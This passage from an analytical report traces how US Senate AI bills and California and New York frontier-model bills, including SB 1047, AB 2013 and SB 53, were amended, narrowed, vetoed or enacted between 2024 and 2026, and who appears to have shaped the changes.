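| Ban on deployment after an intentional violation | Critical-impact systems only | Critical-impact and high-impact systems |
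| Power to investigate | None stated | Yes, including after a report from a third party |
| Lawsuits | By the attorney general, if the secretary refers the case | Unchanged |

The investigation power is the most important addition. Under the 2023 text, the secretary could act "upon learning" of a violation, but would have learned of most violations from the companies. The secretary could ask for more information about a risk assessment but had no stated power to investigate a tip from an employee or customer. The change for developers matters less because the clause on fines still names only deployers.

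The ban on deployment was a penalty for deliberately breaking the law, so it did not conflict with the rule against blocking a release. A company that honestly reported a dangerous system would not have broken its reporting duty, and the secretary could not have kept the system off the market because of the report.

The committee approved S. 3312 by voice vote, and the printed bill cites no written report, so the reasons for these changes are unclear, as with the TEST AI Act. The direct evidence on motives is Nextgov's report that Senator Cruz, who tried and failed to limit the bill to a few high-impact uses, objected to its cost and its effect on innovation. BSA, a trade association for software companies, was more favorable. Its representative Aaron Cooper told Nextgov that the group wanted Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI.

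Industry capture alone does not easily explain this record. Companies hoping to weaken the bill would have had little reason to ask for investigations or wider bans. The deemed-compliance clause looks more like a regulated company's request, but it could equally have come from senators or regulators who wanted to avoid duplicate paperwork.

### S. 4178: a safety institute with fewer functions

Senator Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024 with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The AI Safety Institute already existed, but no statute established it, so a later administration could close or redirect it. Neither version of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lets the institute compel a company to do anything, and both include a statement that the bill creates no new enforcement authority.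 The institute would have relied on public information and whatever companies volunteered.

The original bill lists 20 functions for the institute and the substitute lists seven. Some of the cuts removed only administrative items, such as managing the institute's own work. Others removed whole subjects:

- research on how to measure explainability, interpretability and privacy
- tools to help agencies track incidents in which AI causes harm
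- guidelines for keeping AI systems from violating privacy and other rights
- sharing data about incidents and vulnerabilities with allied governments

The substitute also changed practices for "safe" development and use of AI to practices for "reliable and secure" development and use. Its list of seven functions is not exhaustive, because the institute's functions only "include" them. The institute could still have studied privacy, but would not have been required to. The substitute strengthened the duty to establish the institute by shortening NIST's deadline from a year to 90 days.

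The bill's testbeds changed in much the same way as those in the TEST AI Act. The original gave priority to scenarios in which someone could deploy AI "in a way that poses security risks", while the substitute prioritizes finding security vulnerabilities in the systems themselves. Like the TEST AI Act, the substitute has NIST and the Energy Department run the program jointly and ends it after seven years. It still includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats on the list of subjects.

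The original also offered voluntary tests to companies that sell foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The tests would have measured accuracy, effectiveness and bias and looked for unexpected behavior, with public reports where officials thought them appropriate. The substitute kept the offer and extended it to companies that build agents and robots on such models, but it no longer specified what to measure or mentioned public reports on the results. It let companies decide which of the information they contributed was confidential, and it exempted that information from public records requests. These terms might have attracted more companies, but outsiders would have learned less from the results.

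These cuts are relevant to one explanation for the narrowing of the TEST AI Act, which is that Senator Luján could leave the broader testing to S. 4178. That bill lost much of its broader testing at the same meeting too.

Industry had little reason to fear the institute. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill in the days before the markup. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, the bill had more than 45 supporters, including AI safety advocates. Companies may have liked the bill because it helped them test their products, because it was voluntary, or because a federal institute might make binding rules seem less urgent. Their endorsements don't show which of these reasons mattered, or that they wanted the cuts.

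### Cruz's amendments to S. 4178

Cruz was the bill's main opponent on the committee. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he called the institute "radical" and said that the bill would write into law powers that President Biden had given NIST. Axios reported before the meeting that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments. Several targeted Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and one would have replaced the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in that order. This moratorium covered federal rules, unlike the one on state AI laws that Congress debated in 2025.

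The table lists the amendments the press described in most detail. The outcomes come from Nextgov, DLA Piper and the trade newspaper Communications Daily (2024).

| Amendment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Prohibit agency policies that encourage "equitable" AI design and related ideas | Adopted |
| Certify and audit outside fellows and consultants who work on AI for agencies | Adopted |
| Rescind Biden's executive order | Rejected, 14 to 12 |
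| Require Congress to approve technology agreements with foreign governments | Rejected |
| Bar the president from regulating AI unless Congress explicitly authorizes it | Rejected |
| Remove the provision establishing the AI Safety Institute | Rejected |
| Remove a requirement for environmental impact assessments | Rejected |
| Limit S. 3312 to uses such as critical infrastructure and national security | Rejected |

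DLA Piper described Cruz's efforts as unsuccessful, but two of his amendments are in the reported text. The more far-reaching one became section 304. It gives the president seven days after enactment to issue a directive prohibiting any agency action that requires, recommends, promotes or encourages any of 13 ideas. The first nine are about race and sex in general, such as the idea that one race is superior to another. The other four concern AI and related systems:

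- Developers should design systems in "an equitable way" that prevents disparate impacts, meaning outcomes that fall more heavily on one group even when nobody intended it.
- Developers should modify input data to prevent such impacts.
- Companies should assess their systems for such impacts before using them.
- Agencies should check input data against their own view of what counts as bias or misinformation.

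The section would have applied to every federal agency, and to both voluntary guidance and binding rules. NIST could not have advised the vendor of the hiring model to check, as a matter of equity, whether women got lower scores than men. Federal job discrimination law would have remained in force, but agencies would have had much less freedom to suggest ways of finding violations early. The bill as introduced would have offered companies tests for bias, but the version the committee approved would have banned much of the advice those tests would support.

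Democrats could have blocked section 304, since they held a majority on the committee and used it to save Biden's order. Cantwell told Cruz that the order was not in any of the bills before the committee, according to Communications Daily. Yet she let section 304 into her own bill, S. 4178. The committee published no written report on the bill, and its press release doesn't mention the amendment.

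The most likely explanation is that she gave way to get the bill out of committee. Axios reported that she and Cruz were negotiating over which bills to take up and how to change them, that the markup had already slipped several times, and that debating all of his amendments could have taken hours. She may also have expected to remove section 304 before a floor vote, but it was still in the bill when she reported it on December 18. The moratorium amendment had included similar language on race and sex, so Cruz appears to have got one part of a much larger demand, as one would expect from ordinary bargaining.

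His other successful amendment, section 305, was aimed at regulatory capture. A senior Republican aide told Axios that Big Tech had captured the Biden administration's approach to AI, and pointed to former technology workers who had taken government jobs. The section requires fellows, contractors and consultants who work on AI under the bill to certify that they will not perform "inherently governmental functions", and each agency's inspector general to report every year on who pays them. This is milder than Nextgov's description of the amendment as a ban on people linked to Big Tech working on AI policy.

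Cruz made a related argument in his opening remarks, quoted by Transformer, that AI entrepreneurs exaggerated the dangers of their products and then asked the government to save them from themselves. In this version of the capture argument, companies want regulation, presumably because it would hurt smaller competitors. People who blame capture for weak bills usually assume that companies oppose regulation. The endorsements from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft are consistent with both views, because S. 4178 created a federal role in AI safety without giving the institute power over anyone.

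### S. 4495: from every agency use to high-risk uses

Senator Peters introduced the PREPARED for AI Act in June 2024 with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. The bill went through a different committee from the others, and Tillis did not sit on that committee. Comparing it with the other bills helps to separate Cruz's influence from more general pressures.

The original text of the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) covered nearly everything agencies do with AI. Each agency had to sort its uses into at least four classes, from low to unacceptable risk, and publish its classification system. An agency that missed the deadline could not develop, buy or use AI until it complied. Vendors had to document their systems when an agency asked, with further details for medium-risk and high-risk uses. The documents included the demographic makeup of training data, known discriminatory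 effects and estimated energy use.

The substitute concentrates on high-risk uses, broadly those that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies still have to evaluate and test such uses before deployment and monitor them afterwards, and each agency still needs a chief AI officer. Several duties became weaker:

- The original covered independent regulatory agencies, a group that includes the Federal Trade Commission. The substitute excludes them.
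- The White House budget office originally had to "ensure" that agencies carried out the act within a year. It now has to "facilitate" the work, with no deadline.
- Contracts for high-risk systems originally had to give the agency a right to suspend use if the risks became unacceptable. They now have to state that the agency "may consider" suspending it.
- The original banned three specific uses and anything else an agency found to pose an unacceptable risk. The substitute bans only the three: reading emotions from faces, sorting people by traits such as race or religion on the basis of biometric data, and social scoring.

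But the substitute also adds minimum cybersecurity standards to the rules for buying AI, and requires vendors of high-risk systems to disclose potential risks. It names "algorithmic bias" as an example of the harmful failures that vendors and agencies must report. That same week, the Commerce Committee removed references to bias from its own bills. Whether senators cut such references that summer therefore seems to have depended on the committee, which fits the idea that Cantwell's colleagues were adjusting their bills to accommodate Cruz.

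S. 4495 is the only one of the three bills with a written report. In it, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs uses three cases to explain why the bill is needed. An AI model for assessing drug addiction led to the denial of painkillers to patients in severe pain. A translation tool in an immigration court contributed to the wrongful denial of an Afghan refugee's asylum claim. An algorithm for approving mortgages rejected applicants of color whose backgrounds were similar to those of white applicants. These cases involve ordinary failure and bias rather than hacking, and the TEST AI Act stopped emphasizing such problems.

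The third case also shows a drawback of the narrowing. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which is responsible for the mortgage algorithm, is one of the independent regulators that the substitute leaves out. The report notes that the agency lacks insight into how the algorithm scores people, but it doesn't discuss the agency's exclusion. It describes the substitute's changes, including the focus on high-risk uses, without giving reasons for them.

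Cost is a possible reason. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the cost of the bill, as reported by committee, at $86 million over five years.

| Part of the bill | Estimated spending, 2025 to 2029 |
|---|---|
| Pilot program for buying commercial technology in phases | $55 million |
| Pilot program for research and prototypes | $22 million |
| Writing policies and reporting to Congress | $9 million |

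The two pilot programs, meant to help agencies buy and develop technology faster, account for about 90% of the total estimated cost. The sponsors kept both, with the original limits on contract size. Policies and reports, the part closest to oversight, account for about 10%. The original bill would have required more of that work, and the office did not publish a separate estimate for it, but the figures are little evidence that oversight had to shrink because it was expensive.

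The committee's Republicans still opposed the narrower bill. The three who were present voted against it, and four absent Republicans recorded their opposition. Peters may have narrowed the bill to attract their votes, or to satisfy Tillis, the agencies or their suppliers. The report doesn't say who asked for the changes.

### No floor vote for the three bills, and a law from the same markup

None of the three bills reached a vote of the full Senate. The law firm Mintz predicted this in August in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), because the markup came just before the summer recess in an election year. Mintz thought the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, might attach some of the AI provisions to must-pass bills at the end of the year, and DLA Piper named the defense authorization bill as one possibility.

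The committees then took four and a half months to file their texts. Peters reported S. 4495 on December 16, and Cantwell reported S. 3312 and S. 4178 on December 18. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) lists no action on S. 3312 after that date. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) shows that S. 4178 was placed on the Senate calendar the same day and went no further. With so little time left, the bills would have needed unanimous consent to pass, and all three lapsed when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Narrowing may have helped them get out of committee, but none received a floor vote.

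Another bill from the Commerce Committee's markup, the Take It Down Act, became law. Written by Cruz and Klobuchar, it makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Social media sites and similar platforms must remove such images when a victim asks. The committee approved it in the same block of bills as the TEST AI Act. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House did not act before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

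The act imposes a legal duty on companies and penalizes those that ignore it. So Congress was willing to bind technology companies in a law about AI, and Cruz, the most persistent critic of the other bills, was the lead sponsor. He cited it as an example of the targeted approach he wanted in his opening statement at the Senate Commerce Committee markup, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

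Several differences could explain its success. The harm it addresses is specific and has identifiable victims. A platform's duty to remove an image begins when a victim reports it, so no one has to define trustworthiness or judge in advance which AI systems are dangerous. Its sponsor was also the committee's senior Republican, who became chairman in 2025 when his party took control of the Senate. We can't tell from one act which of these mattered most. The act is also a different kind of law from S. 3312. It regulates what people publish and what platforms host, and doesn't require companies to test AI models before releasing them.

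## California in 2024: SB 1047 loses its regulator and most penalties before harm, then is vetoed

The federal bills of 2024, including S. 3312, mostly let companies decide whether to release the AI models they built. California's SB 1047, from the same year, would have made it illegal to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

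State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7. In California, the legislator who files a bill is called its author, and its sponsors are outside organizations that promote it and often help write it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth group.

The bill covered only extreme harms: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; damage of at least $500 million from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's own criminal conduct; and other harms of similar severity. It never covered bias or everyday errors, so legislators could not narrow it the way the Senate narrowed the TEST AI Act. Instead, they changed which companies it bound, what those companies had to show, and what happened if they failed.

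### The main versions

The bill tracker LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September. The table compares three of them. The first is the March 20 text, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarizes. The second is the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes for a June 18 hearing. The third is the version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

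| Subject | March 20 | June 18 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing | The same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
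| Certification | To a new state division, with a perjury clause | The same | To the attorney general, without a perjury clause |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Auditor's certificate required before release, from 2028 | Independent audit every year, from 2026 |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | The same division, under a five-member board | An existing agency and a nine-member board |
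| Attorney general's powers before harm | Fines for any violation; injunctions only for an imminent threat | The same | Injunctions for any violation; fines only for an imminent threat |
| Whistleblowers | Employees may report violations to the attorney general | The same | Employees and contractors may also report dangers that break no law, and may go to the labor commissioner |

The figure of 10²⁶ is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. The Assembly committee estimated that this was about ten times the number used to train any model that existed in June 2024. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, and usually takes far less computing.

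### June: fewer models, heavier duties

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1. Wiener then rewrote parts of it in early June to answer industry complaints, according to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. He added the $100 million cost minimum and removed the clause on models with similar performance. Critics had worried that this clause would eventually cover small developers, because a cheap new model can often match an expensive old one.

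The cost minimum also meant that the bill could cover fewer models as computing got cheaper. If computing prices halved, a model that once cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million and fall outside the law, however dangerous it was. The state could adjust the 10²⁶ figure from 2027, but the committee noted that only new legislation could change the $100 million minimum.

On June 18 the privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made the bill stricter in several ways. The version it received let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" for a model with no dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers had to make this judgment before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and abolished it, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the risks.

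The committee also made audits compulsory and tightened the rule on releasing dangerous models. Developers had been required only to "refrain" from releasing them, which arguably meant trying not to. The committee changed the wording to "shall not". Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

Two less visible changes went the other way. The committee removed the instruction to developers not to start training a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The new text also required developers to "consider" guidance, whereas the earlier text had required them to "implement" official guidance and industry best practices.

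### August: what the changes meant in practice

The largest concessions came on August 15, when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, and limited fines on developers to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors.

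A hypothetical case shows the combined effect. A company spends $200 million on computing to train a model. Its safety protocol promises to test whether the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The company skips the test to meet a launch date, its chief technology officer tells the state that it followed the protocol, and nobody gets hurt.

Under the June text, the officer could have faced a perjury charge. The division would have reviewed the company's certification and could have reported problems to the attorney general, who could then have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. Based on computing costs alone, that limit would have been $20 million.

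Under the final text, the state could not have fined the company for skipping the test unless the violation created an imminent threat. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order the company to run it. The final bill attached no special conditions to this power, whereas the earlier versions had allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat. But Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the attorney general would have had to show that skipping the test threatened such injury.

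The state might also have had more trouble finding out about the skipped test. The division's staff would have specialized in reading these filings, and developers' fees would have paid for the work. Calvin wrote that the division's three most important jobs moved to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors. Those jobs did not include reviewing each company's certification. The final bill relied more on the yearly audit. An auditor could not have made the company run the skipped test but could have exposed the omission, because the bill required companies to publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed.

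The amendments removed a specific warning that a person who signed a false statement could be prosecuted for perjury. This change is usually summarized as civil penalties replacing criminal ones, which is only partly right. Under the amended bill, a false statement to the attorney general would have led to a fine only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would still have applied, as Calvin pointed out, so an officer could not have lied freely.

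If the model later helped someone release a virus, the state could have sought damages and a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation, but the fine would have been small compared with the harm already done.

### Who asked for the August amendments

The best evidence of where the amendments came from is a letter that the AI company Anthropic (2024) sent on July 23 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. Anthropic declined to support the bill as it stood and listed the changes that would win its support. Comparing the amendments with that list, the June committee analysis and Calvin's explanations gives at least one likely source for most of them.

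| August amendment | Who had asked for it or agreed to it |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic; unnamed parties worried about overhead, according to Calvin |
| Remove the perjury clause | Anthropic; the Chamber of Commerce had objected to criminal liability in June |
| Limit fines before harm | Anthropic, on somewhat different terms; Wiener had promised the privacy committee to rework enforcement |
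| Count the quality of a safety protocol as evidence of reasonable care | Anthropic |
| Record specific tests before release, rather than list them before training | Anthropic |
| Publish protocols with redactions | Anthropic |
| Drop a rule requiring uniform public prices | Anthropic; startups and larger companies, according to Calvin |
| Set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | Anthropic, as part of a higher threshold; Calvin presents it as protection for open-source developers |
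| Enlarge the board; move a planned public computing cluster to the University of California; revise an exception for public information | Wiener had promised the privacy committee further work on all three |
| Make the rules for auditors binding | No request on record |

Anthropic did not get all the changes it wanted. It asked for 15 days to report safety incidents, but the bill kept the 72-hour deadline. The bill also still required cloud computing companies to identify customers who buy enough capacity to train a covered model, a duty Anthropic wanted removed. Anthropic also wanted to limit whistleblower protection to reports of false statements and breaches of a company's own protocol. The final text instead protected employees who reported a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law, although it no longer required contractors to run their own reporting systems.

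On fines, the amended bill was weaker than the version that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had offered to support. The changes proposed in Anthropic's letter would have let the state act before any harm if a company failed to carry out its protocol or lied about it. The final text did not allow a fine for either violation alone.

The $10 million minimum may also have excluded more than anyone intended. The privacy committee had noted that a model's behavior can start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or word fragments, while GPT-4 reportedly learned from 13 trillion. A cheap modification could therefore make a safe model dangerous. The final bill made original developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models, but it counted fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, developers were not responsible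 for cheaply modified copies. This was probably a drafting mistake, since Calvin describes the minimum only as protection for people who fine-tune models. Developers would still have had to consider later modifications in their safety protocols.

Anthropic's letter likely influenced the amendments, given the number of close matches between them. The matches do not prove this, because several parties wanted the same things and Wiener had promised some changes a month before Anthropic wrote.

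### Whether the core survived

Calvin argued that the amendments narrowed liability "in a manner that still protects public safety". Much of the final text supports him. Developers would still have had to write and follow a safety protocol, protect their models from theft, be able to shut them down, test them before release, report incidents and hire an auditor. The bill also still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

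Anthropic preferred the new version for a different reason. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on August 21 that the bill was about "halfway" between the earlier text and the one it had proposed, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The company thought detailed rules would lock in bad practices, because nobody yet knew which safety measures worked best. Its own policy had proved ambiguous in many places the first time the company used it on a product. Anthropic wanted the state to let companies choose their methods but hold them liable if a poor choice contributed to a catastrophe.

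The case against the amendments is that lawsuits after the fact are a poor deterrent for the harms the bill targeted. A company can't pay damages that exceed everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to guard against mass casualties. The threat has even less effect on a company that believes its model is safe. Fines for skipping a test, by contrast, can apply before any harm occurs.

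Under the new "reasonable care" standard, courts would have considered how a company's protocol compared with its competitors', so a weak protocol would have looked normal if every large developer had one. But reasonable care is a familiar standard in American law, and judges would have had less trouble applying it than "reasonable assurance", which the June text defined only by what it did not mean.

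Most of the duties survived in some form, but the penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm became much weaker. The protocol and testing duties therefore count as weakened. The whistleblower rules became stronger over the year. The audit duty also became stronger in most respects, because the March text had left audits largely to the developer.

### The veto

Many opponents did not change their minds. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly speaker on August 19, acknowledging that the amendments had improved the bill but citing "substantial problems" with its "underlying construct". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the country's lead in technology. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the U.S. House, was still criticizing the bill as it went to the governor, according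 to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024).

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) made two main objections. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The second was that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would impose strict rules on a large model even for basic tasks but none on a small one used for critical decisions or sensitive data.

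Newsom vetoed the bill without rejecting its aim. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that it might have to act without Congress, and that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with a veto, since the bill would mainly have required companies that spend $100 million on a model to adopt and follow a safety protocol.

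Wiener's concessions could not have met Newsom's objections. In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating models by size and cost, not to the kind of severity Wiener had reduced by cutting the regulator, the perjury clause and many of the fines. The June amendments had made the bill more dependent on size and cost by removing the clause on similar performance, which would have covered some smaller models, though probably not specialized ones. Wiener had removed it to reassure small developers.

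Wiener would have had to write a different bill to satisfy Newsom. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said he would have welcomed the governor's objections while the legislature could still amend the text. Newsom had a finished text to sign or reject, whereas a New York governor with similar doubts could have negotiated a chapter amendment.

Another possibility is that Newsom's stated reasons did not decide the veto. Teri Olle, who directed one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry. The Chamber of Commerce had complained in June that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", which is close to Newsom's second objection. The resemblance hints at industry influence, but people with no financial interest can hold the same view, and the veto message does not show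 where he got it. The industry was also divided. Anthropic came close to endorsing the bill, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it partly because it thought the rules would entrench the largest AI companies.

### AB 2013: a disclosure law without its own penalties

Newsom noted in the same message that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. AB 2013, which became law that September, requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content) to post information about their training data on their websites. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill's text changed.

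After the bill's introduction in January 2024, early revisions expanded what developers had to disclose to include personal and consumer information, statistics about the data, and any modifications to it. Supporters argued that Californians could not choose sensibly between AI products without knowing what went into them. The California Labor Federation later backed the bill because employers might use AI to hire and evaluate workers.

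Opponents said that the bill was technically impractical, that its terms were vague and that it would expose trade secrets. The text then became narrower at several stages:

- Committee amendments replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and narrowed the definition of AI.
- The Senate version let developers give the number of data points as a general range and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft.
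- Senate floor amendments limited the bill to generative AI and put the duty on a system's original developer, even if someone else had modified it.

Shen and colleagues attribute these changes to the opponents' objections. The amendments followed committee analyses that recorded those objections, which is good evidence of influence but does not show which organization secured which changes in wording.

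AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to depend on California's general law against unfair competition, which lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue only after losing money because of the missing disclosure, and can win an injunction or restitution but no penalty. A novelist might well be harmed when a company trains a model on her book, but she would have trouble showing that the company's failure to disclose it cost her money.

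Companies have partly complied with the law. OpenAI posted a short general description. Google published one brief statement covering products ranging from advertising to its Gemini models, saying that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail. The study found that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect anyone's privacy or copyright. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to give up trade secrets.

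Newsom faulted SB 1047 for applying whether or not a system was used in high-risk settings, and AB 2013 does the same. Opponents had asked the legislature to limit AB 2013 to high-risk AI, but it did not, so developers must disclose their data even for systems used only for low-risk tasks. AB 2013 also lacks SB 1047's $100 million minimum and binds many more companies than that bill would have. Newsom still signed it, which suggests that the weight of the duties mattered more in the veto than his message implies, since posting a summary on a website burdens a company far less than a ban on releasing its model. Wiener's next bill on large AI models, SB 53 of 2025, relied mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it.

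## State laws of 2025 and 2026: disclosure passes, and Illinois adds audits

Three states now have laws for the companies that train the most capable AI models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December and rewrote it in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. None bans the release of a dangerous model, although SB 1047 would have. Only the Illinois law requires an outside audit.

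### SB 53 grew before it shrank

SB 53 began with two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. That version required no safety plans, incident reports or audits, and the California Senate passed it 37 to 0. In July 2025, Bennett's *Analysis of SB 53* (2025), written for the Assembly's privacy committee, still listed the bill's subject as CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers.

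The safety rules came from an expert group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. In its report of June 17, 2025, the group recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. On July 9 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments based on the report. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the main ones. The largest developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees who reported dangers. It would also require independent audits from 2030, its main means of verification.

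The privacy committee approved the larger bill 10 to 0, but two sets of amendments then narrowed it. The first came on August 29, when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file, and a longer set followed on September 5. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a second hearing on September 11, lists thirteen kinds of narrowing since July. The table shows the most important changes, including one that widened the bill.

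| Subject | July 2025 | Final text | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None | August 29 |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million a year | Over $500 million a year | August 29 |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable if it results in death or injury | September 5 |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | September 5 |
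| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | 100 | More than 50 | September 5 |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Probably September 5 |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | By September 5 |
| Updating which companies the law covers | Attorney general could issue regulations | Department of Technology can only advise the legislature | By September 5 |

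Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and, with some further training, remove its safeguards. The dates come mainly from the San Francisco Public Press and the Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Transformer still described contractors as protected after the August amendments, so they probably lost that protection in September.

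The loss of audits and the cut in whistleblower protection compounded each other. Transformer wrote that without audits, catching a company that broke its own safety plan would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. A week later, lawmakers narrowed the bill to protect fewer insiders. Employees it doesn't cover can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law only covers reports of illegal acts, and a developer can create a serious danger without breaking any law.

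Companies with less than $500 million in revenue still have obligations if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a short report on the model, covering such things as its intended uses and the languages it supports. They must also report incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. They do not need a safety plan, which the final text calls a frontier AI framework.

SB 53 is stronger than the final version of SB 1047 in one respect. If a company skipped a promised test of whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a fine for a breach even if nothing goes wrong. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has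 to publish a framework. Developers also choose what to promise. The law lists the subjects they must cover but, according to the committee's analysis, "does not prescribe any particular standards", so a developer that never promised the virus test could skip it without breaking the law.

### Who narrowed SB 53

SB 53 has no counterpart to Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, which listed requests that can be compared with the amendments. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes to SB 53 came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a technology trade group. Wiener said in an interview that he could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked his staff who had made particular edits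 and why, they said they were "unable to answer these questions".

On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes only a small part of this request. The Office of Emergency Services may let companies meet a federal standard instead of California's only for incident reporting, and only if the federal standard is at least as strict.

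The sponsor may have dropped some provisions to avoid a second veto, whether or not any company asked him to. The governor had already vetoed one of his bills, and in 2025, unlike in 2024, the governor's office took part while the legislature could still change the text. But the governor's staff also hear from companies, so industry may have influenced the text through them.

The main trade groups still did not support the bill after the cuts. Anthropic supported it, but the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it on September 11, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on September 12. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate agreed the next day, 29 to 8, and that the law was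 filed on September 29, the day Newsom signed it. The Senate had approved the original, smaller bill with no votes against, so adding the safety rules, even in reduced form, lost the bill some support.

### New York passes one RAISE Act and keeps another

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final form. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was closer to SB 1047. It banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. It did not require audits or protect whistleblowers.

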